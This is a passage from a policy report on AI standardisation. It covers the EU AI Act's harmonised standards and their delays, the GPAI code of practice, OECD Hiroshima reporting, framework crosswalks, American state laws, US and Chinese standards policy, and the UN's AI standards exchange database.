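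Industry had reasons to want more use of existing standards. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the Commission in its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* to rely on established industry practice wherever possible to avoid inconsistencies. A company that sells worldwide may now need ISO/IEC 42001 for its customers and a European standard for its regulator. Much of the work, such as training records, internal audits and document control, overlaps, so a certified company does not have to start again. But it must reassess its risks using the Act's definition, which is the step most likely to change its products.

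The EU could also use the Commission's two grounds in a trade dispute under the TBT Agreement to argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for the EU's aims.

### What JTC 21 wrote instead

The replacement for ISO/IEC 42001 is EN 18286, a quality management standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. ISO/IEC 42001 is also for organisations that only use AI, so a hospital could follow it, whereas EN 18286 is meant for the company that supplies the hospital's AI system.

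JTC 21 has divided the other subjects among separate standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the drafts as they stood in January 2026, when only EN 18286 had gone through public enquiry. Three others have advanced since then. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national bodies for enquiry in May. Slovenia's editions of CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), are dated July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

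| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (in January also transparency and human oversight) | National edition of the draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | National edition of the draft, July 2026 |
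| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft, January 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft, January 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Working draft, January 2026 |

The risk management standard is the most important of the drafts because it has to apply the Act's own definition of risk. It also has to account for how autonomous a system is and how much it adapts during operation. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on the same subject, was not an obvious substitute because it uses ISO 31000's definition of risk and contains only recommendations.

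JTC 21 also drew on international work, and Nannini and colleagues list several ISO/IEC texts among the supporting standards. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to evaluate systems that process language. JTC 21 is turning both into European standards. The list also includes a new edition of ISO/IEC 4213, which covers measuring the performance of systems that classify, predict or recommend.

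These international texts describe how to record or measure something. A European and an American laboratory can measure a model's error rate in the same way even if their governments disagree about how high it may be. JTC 21 wrote European texts for most of the duties, where the law decides whom to protect and how well. The committee also drafted its own standard for evaluating computer vision, so the division is not perfect. But it suggests that international standards can support a law on AI most easily when they supply methods and leave the level of protection to the legislature.

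CEN-CENELEC is planning a guide to how the standards fit together, titled *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. Companies will probably need such a guide, because a provider of one high-risk system may have to follow seven main standards and several supporting ones.

#### AI agents

The standards are less certain to suit AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by using other software with little supervision. Nannini and colleagues cite an assessment by The Future Society, a non-profit group, that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. They add that researchers published detailed surveys of attacks on agents too late for the January draft on cybersecurity. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot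 currently satisfy the Act. The law's requirements apply even where the standards have gaps, so the provider of such an agent must still meet them but has no agreed way to do so.

### Late standards and a later law

JTC 21 was due to finish its standards by August 2025, according to Smith, a year before the rules for the uses in Annex III were to apply. But CEN and CENELEC did not adopt the first one, EN 18286, until 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

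The drafters fell behind schedule, but they were not slow for standards work. EN 18286 took just under 38 months from the Commission's first request to adoption, and ISO/IEC 42001 took almost 40 months from project approval to publication. The average European standard takes six years, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The original schedule allowed little more than two years for about ten subjects, several of which had no established test methods, and the final text of the law appeared only halfway through that period.

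CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay by shortening the procedure. They can publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without a further formal vote. The target was to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission also agreed to assess drafts before the enquiry, so that experts could still easily correct any serious faults it found.

Companies complained that they would not have enough time even if the new schedule held, and Bitkom asked for 24 more months. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 AI providers in the EU. The study found the timelines unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The providers and the two organisations behind the study have an interest in later deadlines. Still, they had a point, since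 standards finished in early 2026 would have left about half a year before the law applied.

The EU changed the dates with the "digital omnibus" on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
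|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU laws | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for the uses in Annex III, including those on risk management, data and human oversight, stay the same. Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, were not delayed and have applied since August 2026.

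According to the preamble to the new regulation, the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected, as did member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment. The legislature therefore moved the date of a law partly because private organisations had missed a deadline. A government that relies on standards in this way gives up some control over when its law takes effect, as well as over what the law means in detail.

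Other changes in the omnibus affect how much the standards matter. All small and medium-sized companies may now set up the quality management system in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises. The Commission should also request new standards for products covered by both the AI Act and another EU law, so that a maker of medical devices, for example, does not have to test and document the same thing twice. JTC 21 therefore has more work to do, although ETUC, the European trade union confederation, had expected in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the omnibus would have little effect on the work already under way.

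Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Whether the extra time helps depends on when the remaining standards are ready. If JTC 21 had finished all of them by the end of 2026, providers would have had about 11 months before December 2027, less the time the Commission needs to check and cite each one, which was about three months for EN 18286. Meanwhile, patients and job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections.

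A supplier can already follow EN 18286 to show that it has procedures for managing risk. But until the Commission cites the risk management standard, the supplier has no agreed way to show that those procedures meet Article 9.

If the standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. In October 2026 it proposed wider reforms to European standard-setting, which aim to cut the average time from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal includes clearer deadlines, clearer rules for common specifications and wider use of technical specifications from outside the recognised organisations. The wider use of outside specifications could create competition for ISO and IEC, since other bodies'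 specifications might also support EU law.

### The dispute over legitimacy

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but the standards have legal effects, and European courts have been working out the consequences for a decade. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because the standard was part of EU law. The Court based this partly on the Commission's duty to subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

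*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after the Commission refused to give two non-profit groups four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure overrode those interests, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling threatens the income of standards bodies, which sell their texts. It also affects ISO and IEC, because many European standards reproduce theirs. The two organisations brought their own court action over free access.

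For AI, the dispute centres on a complaint that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that standards with such an effect on fundamental rights should be written in an open process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

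The Commission answered that a standard has legal effects only after its citation, so the ruling on access does not cover drafts or minutes. It said that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude all companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. It also pointed to safeguards: anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the Commission reviews the result, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after its citation.

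#### How large is industry's share?

The Commission has no official statistics on who sits in JTC 21. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. A task group sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half.

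If that is right, companies and consultancies are a minority. But the result depends on who answered and how they described themselves, since a consultant who works for technology companies might count as independent. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. One engineer whose employer pays for full-time work on standards can write more of a text than several academics who attend occasionally.

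The EU tries to offset this by funding four organisations that represent wider interests in all kinds of standards work. On average it gives about €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. These groups have a stronger position in Europe than in SC 42, where such organisations take part only as liaisons. They still report difficulties with the length and cost of the process.

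The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

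The Commission has the better legal argument, since drafts give no presumption of conformity. Its critics have a practical argument, because the public gains a right to read a standard only when its wording is settled, and by then the main remedy is a formal objection, which citizens cannot bring themselves. Skipping the final vote for six drafts makes the enquiry more important, since it may be the last chance to change them. Nannini and colleagues, who studied the drafts closely, could describe most of them only by subject because the contents were confidential.

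### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The two requests covered only high-risk systems and left out general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. But the Act has a separate chapter on these models, and its duties for new ones have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations. SC 42 had no standard for such models either.

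In July 2025, less than a year after the Act came into force, the EU published a code of practice to fill this gap. Until a harmonised standard exists, companies can use the code to show that they meet their obligations, though they may choose other ways to comply. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

The code is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 on some of the same subjects. ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company under the code must allocate four responsibilities: oversight of systemic risk, ownership of it, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must describe the allocation in its safety and security framework and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.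 It must also promote a healthy risk culture.

Even the code needed interpretation. The Commission published its analysis 15 months later and concentrated on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification. It drew on practice in other safety-critical industries and added a detailed checklist for companies. A standard would normally provide this kind of detail, but a code can appear sooner because national bodies do not have to vote on it.

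## 2023 to 2026: how the G7, the OECD and national governments used the standards

The G7, a forum of seven wealthy democracies, published a code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, 21 months before the EU did. Unlike the EU's code, it is not tied to a law. Governments outside the EU have also mostly used ISO and IEC standards without requiring companies to follow them. They encourage companies to use the standards, compare them with their own frameworks, republish them as national standards or, in a few American states, mention them in legislation.

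### The Hiroshima code and company reports

The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the non-profit policy group CAIDP, lists the code's 11 actions. One encourages companies to help develop international technical standards and to adopt them "where appropriate". This action covers subjects such as testing methods, cybersecurity and ways to mark AI-generated content, but names no standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was published seven weeks after the code. A developer could claim to have taken this action by sending one engineer to SC 42, even if it applied none of the committee's standards.

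In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries and launched the final version in February 2025. Companies describe how they manage risk, security and transparency, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

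It is unclear how often these reports cite ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of them by theme, such as governance and content authentication. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes the companies' security practices as "often aligned with ISO or NIST standards". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. This description is weak evidence that developers rely on ISO/IEC 42001, because it gives no figure and may refer to ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known ISO standard for cybersecurity.

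Anyone can search the reports by keyword, but a mention of ISO/IEC 42001 could refer to a certificate, a plan to get one or a general comparison. The OECD warns that taking part in the framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". Brookings, a think tank in Washington, found that the framework's approach limits how well the reports can be compared and leaves its purpose and audience unclear.

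The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers now answer different questions, so a company that only uses AI no longer has to explain how it trains models. OECD (2026) lists 55 organisations that promised to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, although organisations can report without having promised to.

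One aim of the new version is interoperability, which in governance means that countries can recognise each other's terms, tests and evidence without identical rules. The OECD says it aligned the questions with several widely used approaches to risk management. Its launch announcement names the Hiroshima code but not ISO/IEC 42001.

Political support for the Hiroshima process may be weakening. G7 leaders met in Évian, France, less than three weeks after the launch, and their published texts did not mention the process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

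### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it has already covered. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, which appeared in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, has no certification, and groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

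Dhiman matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 on context and leadership with NIST's Govern function. One row of such a crosswalk might look like this:

| NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence that serves both | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1: roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk are documented and clear to staff | Clause 5.3: top management assigns responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and communicates them | A signed list of who is responsible for what, and proof that staff have seen it | Whether both documents cover the same AI systems |

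The hospital from the earlier example made its head of emergency medicine responsible for the triage model and told staff. It can show the document recording this both to an ISO auditor and to a customer or agency that asks about the NIST framework, which saves work.

However, the hospital limited its AI management system to the emergency department. If it applies the NIST framework to the whole organisation, it also needs to name someone responsible for the radiology model, and it can no longer use the same document for both.

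A match can also hide a difference in substance. The NIST framework recommends that organisations determine and document how much risk they tolerate, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to set risk criteria. These items match well, but two hospitals with very different limits on missed emergencies could satisfy both, because neither text sets the limit.

Dhiman argues that many crosswalks make frameworks look interchangeable when they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system, the NIST framework to risk management, and the EU's AI Act to particular systems and the companies responsible for them. A credit-scoring model is high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, even if the bank's own assessment finds little danger, and a crosswalk cannot make that assessment count as compliance.

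Two crosswalks also cannot safely be combined to infer a third. If a national framework partly matches NIST's, and NIST's partly matches ISO/IEC 42001, the two matches may cover different parts of NIST's framework, and the national framework may have little in common with ISO/IEC 42001. Singapore avoided this problem by matching AI Verify, its testing framework, directly with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

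### National editions

Australia, China and Japan have joined India in publishing ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. The Australian edition appeared in early 2024, China's GB/T 45081 later that year and Japan's JIS Q 42001 in 2025. A national edition is still voluntary, but it gives companies a text in their own language or national catalogue and officials a standard number to cite in contracts and guidance.

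In 2024 the Australian government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails, which it aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. A year later it replaced them with guidance built on six practices. It could make this change quickly because nobody's legal position depended on the guardrails.

### Legal credit in American states

Colorado gave ISO/IEC 42001 its most prominent place in American law, but has since removed it. A 2024 statute required organisations that used high-risk AI to have a risk management programme. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explained that the programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, following these frameworks could also provide an affirmative defence, which protects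 a defendant from liability even if the accusation is true.

In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI law. The Senate had passed it by 34 votes to 1. The new law mentions neither ISO nor NIST and gives no credit for following any outside framework. According to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the legislature removed the requirements for a risk management programme and annual impact assessments. It also removed the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, so the earlier law's defence would have had little left to protect against.

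The new law gives rights to individuals and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. An employer that uses AI to reject a job applicant must explain the AI's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks, the employer must also offer, as far as commercially reasonable, a review by a person who can change the decision. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not excuse the employer from these duties, but the records supporting the certificate may help show that the employer complied.

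Other states treat outside frameworks in quite different ways:

| State | What the law does with outside frameworks | Does it name ISO/IEC 42001? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024, replaced) | Made them a yardstick for a compulsory risk programme and offered a defence | Yes |
| Colorado (2026) | Does not use them | No |
| Texas | Makes following one a condition of one defence | No, but accepts internationally recognised frameworks |
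| Montana | Requires some operators of critical infrastructure to consider them | Yes, but with the wrong number |
| California | Requires frontier developers to disclose whether and how far they use standards | No |
| New York | Requires developers to disclose how they handle standards | No |

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives a company a defence only if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. Fryc describes the provision more broadly, as a defence for companies that comply with a recognised framework. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 could argue that it qualifies, but a court might have to decide whether a management system standard is a "risk management framework" under the statute.

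The Texas defence matters because penalties can reach $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot fix. But a company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint from a developer or user has the same protection without following any framework, so ISO/IEC 42001 adds little benefit in Texas.

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) refers to "the ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard", a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001. The mistake probably has no practical effect, since operators may also consider any other internationally recognised framework. They only have to consider the guidance when they write a risk policy, which they may do after putting the system into use.

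None of these laws now gives a company a legal benefit tied to ISO/IEC 42001 by name. A Washington State bill, HB 2157, would have created one by presuming that companies following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 complied with the statute. The EU's presumption of conformity is similar, but the European Commission first checks the standard against the law, and ISO/IEC 42001 failed that check.

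#### Standards as evidence in court

Courts can give weight to a standard even if no statute mentions it. In negligence cases, American judges often accept industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. Fryc concludes that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming "de facto legal requirements". His forecast is plausible, but the rulings he cites for the general principle involve defendants such as a school district and a cruise line, so they do not establish how a judge would treat an AI management system.

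Following a standard does not guarantee protection either. Fryc lists cases in which courts allowed punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards but knew of a remaining danger. If a patient sued the hospital that accepted 250 missed emergencies a year, the hospital's certificate might help its defence, but its managers' signed approval would show that they knew of the risk.

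### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, chose to write a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. They must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. They must also address risks from other private companies' use of AI, but have more freedom in how they do so. The convention's definition of an AI system is almost the same as the OECD's.

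Its optional impact assessment method, HUDERIA, has four parts. An organisation first examines the system and its setting to decide whether a full assessment is needed. It then consults the people the system may affect, assesses how serious and likely the harm to their rights is, and plans how to prevent or repair it. ISO/IEC 42005 overlaps with much of this method, but HUDERIA starts from rights that states have already agreed to protect, which gives an assessor a firmer reason to object when an organisation treats harm to a minority as acceptable.

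At a standards summit in Seoul in December 2025, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, Bjørn Berge, called the convention and HUDERIA "a crucial bridge between human rights and technical standards". For now, an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using HUDERIA, and the convention does not require states to adopt any ISO standard.

### American policy

The United States has long preferred industry to lead the development of standards, with government support. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) applied this policy to AI. It called for open, consensus-based work with other countries and sorted subjects by whether the science behind them was mature enough for a standard. The maturity of the science matters because a committee can agree on a test before anyone knows whether it measures the right thing.

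In 2025 NIST also began a pilot project on "zero drafts". The agency collects public comments, writes an early text and offers it to a standards body, which can change or reject it. The first drafts covered the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. The method saves time at the start of a project and allows comments from people who could not attend years of committee meetings. Writing the early text also gives the United States the same kind of advantage that a project editor has.

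The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more combative. It criticised international bodies for burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The bodies it listed included the UN, the OECD, the G7 and ITU, but not ISO or IEC. The plan told officials to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to counter Chinese influence, which requires them to keep taking part in those bodies.

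In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on AI agents. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and how agents prove their identity.

The most sensitive work on frontier models takes place outside SC 42. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order in June created a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that NIST has only a consultative role in this scheme and that the scheme's link to CAISI's evaluations is unclear. If the methods stay classified, SC 42 cannot turn them into standards.

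### Chinese policy

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, supports the existing standards organisations. It calls for more dialogue between national standards bodies and for work on safety, industry and ethics through ITU, ISO and IEC. All three organisations suit a government that wants a direct role, because the state represents China in ITU and a state agency is China's member of ISO.

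China is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

The new organisation could still affect standards if its members agreed on common tests or promoted the same drafts elsewhere. Any standards it published itself would have to pass the openness test from *US–Tuna II* to count as international under trade law.

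### Is the rivalry splitting the standards?

Some evidence points to a split between China and the G7. The G7's Hiroshima code encouraged companies to develop international standards for labelling AI-generated content, but since September 2025 China has enforced its own mandatory standard. A company that sells in both China and the G7 countries may have to label the same video in two ways.

The two governments are also gathering separate groups of partners. A few weeks before the signing in Shanghai, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At an ITU summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models. CAISI, meanwhile, was making its agreements with individual American companies. Two sets of tests could become established before any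 international committee compares them.

Countries in different political groups can adopt the same ISO standard. Governments have joined these groups for trade, investment or access to computing power, and membership does not determine which technical standards they use.

The evidence for common ground comes mainly from SC 42. China holds one of the committee's officer posts and adopted ISO/IEC 42001 at home, even though the United States provides the chair and secretariat. Drafts need a two-thirds majority, so if all 49 participating members vote, 17 must vote against a draft to block it. Neither country can therefore pass or block a draft without allies.

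Experts also continue to work together outside the committee. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is a report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Two of the three people who led it work in Beijing and the third at Cambridge, and contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Britain's BSI. The report calls for coordinated safety evaluations whose results others can compare and review, and for making standard methods available to more countries.

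The report does not state any government's position, so it is better evidence of what experts would accept than of what Beijing will do. It also found that the gaps are not simply between China and the West. Of the 24 countries Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Many governments therefore have no settled system of their own to defend and could gain from a shared one.

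Rivalry between China and the United States has not yet split SC 42's work, but it has moved some of the most important work outside the committee. Agreement on ISO/IEC 42001 was easier because the standard lets each organisation set its own limits, so the two countries could adopt the same text without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. SC 42's planned specification for red teaming will be harder to agree on because it requires methods for finding dangerous abilities in frontier models, and the governments and companies that know most about these methods have security and commercial reasons to keep them secret.

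## 2023 to 2025: the United Nations turns to the standards bodies

The G7, the EU and the Council of Europe have limited memberships, so most governments had no part in their AI codes and laws. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, to propose a broader approach. Its interim report that December set out principles for new institutions, including that AI governance should be universal and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024, including the creation of an AI standards exchange.

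### What the advisory body found and proposed

The advisory body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, a G7 statement on the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations. The G7 countries had joined all seven initiatives, while 118 countries had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
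| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

These figures describe political initiatives, which have a narrower membership than standards bodies. The table covers 193 countries and ISO has about 170 members, so roughly 90 or more of the 118 must have a national body in ISO. However, some of those bodies cannot vote, and many take no part in SC 42.

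The advisory body also counted the AI standards published by ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The total had risen from 16 in 2020 to 117 by mid-2024, of which ITU had published 79, ISO and IEC 29, and IEEE nine. The advisory body found that these standards had no common language or agreed definitions for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Some standards served narrow technical purposes while others were meant to express ethical principles, and the two kinds did not fit together well. Few agreed standards covered AI's energy consumption. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, complained that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

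SC 42 had published a vocabulary in 2022, but governments preferred the OECD's definition of an AI system. The complaint about definitions was therefore often a problem of organisations using different ones.

The advisory body did not want the UN to write more standards. It proposed an exchange with three tasks:

- to keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems
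- to debate and evaluate the standards and the processes for creating them
- to identify gaps where new standards are needed.

The exchange would bring together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and representatives of the proposed scientific panel on AI. The panel's scientists could have advised on whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which a committee vote cannot establish. The advisory body also suggested an annual summit led by ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE. It said safety standards might one day give an international agency a basis for monitoring and verification, but it did not propose such a role at the time.

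### What the Global Digital Compact kept

In the same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. They agreed to create the scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which became the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They were less ambitious on standards, calling in paragraph 58 for standards bodies to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

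ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes paragraphs 58 to 60 as proposing an exchange to make it easier to share information about AI standards. Sharing information covers part of the register, but not the evaluation of standards. In October 2024, at the first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi, ISO, IEC and ITU offered to build a database by 2025.

### From exchange to database

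The database opened in Geneva on 11 July 2025, during ITU's annual AI for Good summit. ITU called the day the "International AI Standards Exchange" and held workshops around it from 8 July. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), a transcript and summary of the launch, the database contained more than 700 standards and technical reports from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols. By June 2026 the total had passed 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*.

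The database's 700 documents in 2025 include drafts and technical reports as well as standards, and they come from more organisations than the 117 standards counted in 2024. The difference between the two figures therefore overstates the growth in standards.

| What the advisory body proposed | What existed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| A register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI | A searchable database of standards and reports, sorted by industry and use |
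| Debate and evaluation of standards and the processes behind them | Panels and workshops in Geneva, and summits in New Delhi and Seoul |
| Identification of gaps | A map of existing standards on the authenticity of images, video and sound |
| Seats for standards bodies, companies, civil society and the scientific panel | A steering committee of standards bodies |
| Support from a UN office for AI | A database led by ITU |

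At the launch, ITU staff searched for standards on AI in health and found three from IEEE. A health ministry could search the same way for tests of a model that sorts emergency patients. This would save time and might turn up documents the ministry didn't know about. But the ministry would not learn from the search which test is most reliable, whether two standards contradict each other, or whether any of them suits a hospital with few nurses.

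Paul Gaskell, a British official, told the launch panel that users of the UK's existing standards database found it helpful for awareness and understanding. This is a reasonable argument for a directory, but it does not show that governments with access to one write better rules.

At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the usual standards cycle as "not fit for purpose for what AI needs". He said that the number of standards often confused governments and companies. In addition to the directory, he wanted regular meetings to discuss how standards work in practice and to reduce overlap, and links to the UN Scientific Panel, which did not yet have any members. ITU reports that participants in a roundtable of 100 leaders on the same day wanted clearer AI terms across laws such as the EU's AI Act and those of American states. A register of definitions would have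 helped, but ITU lists only standards, news and training as the database's components.

### The Seoul Statement

ISO, IEC and ITU held their second summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), a press release from the opening day, expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later counted about 270 from 49. The three organisations issued the Seoul Statement in their own names, so it does not commit governments. They promised to:

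1. take "socio-technical dimensions" into account in standards, meaning how AI interacts with people, organisations and society
2. "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights"
3. strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
4. increase cooperation between the public and private sectors on capacity building.

None of these commitments has a deadline, a target or a named person in charge. Capacity building is the easiest to check, because outsiders can count courses and the people who complete them. They could also check inclusiveness if the organisations published how many developing countries send experts and how many consumer groups or trade unions comment on drafts, but the Statement does not promise these figures. The socio-technical commitment is vaguer, since almost any standard that mentions users could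 count. The commitment to deepen the understanding of human rights is also vague, since a single seminar might satisfy it.

Most of the visible follow-up in 2026 has come from ITU. In a briefing for member states, ITU (2026) listed training on standards as "coming in 2026", and by June the database had a section for courses. In *AI for Good 2026*, Seizo Onoe (2026), who directs ITU's standards work, also announced an AI for Good Lab to help developing countries with skills, standards and policy. A good test of both projects would be how many of their trainees later join a drafting group.

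The community behind the database has also grown, and Onoe reports that the database now includes standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications body, and TTA, a Korean association. These additions make the database more complete, but they don't bring in the consumer groups and trade unions that find it hard to take part in standards work.

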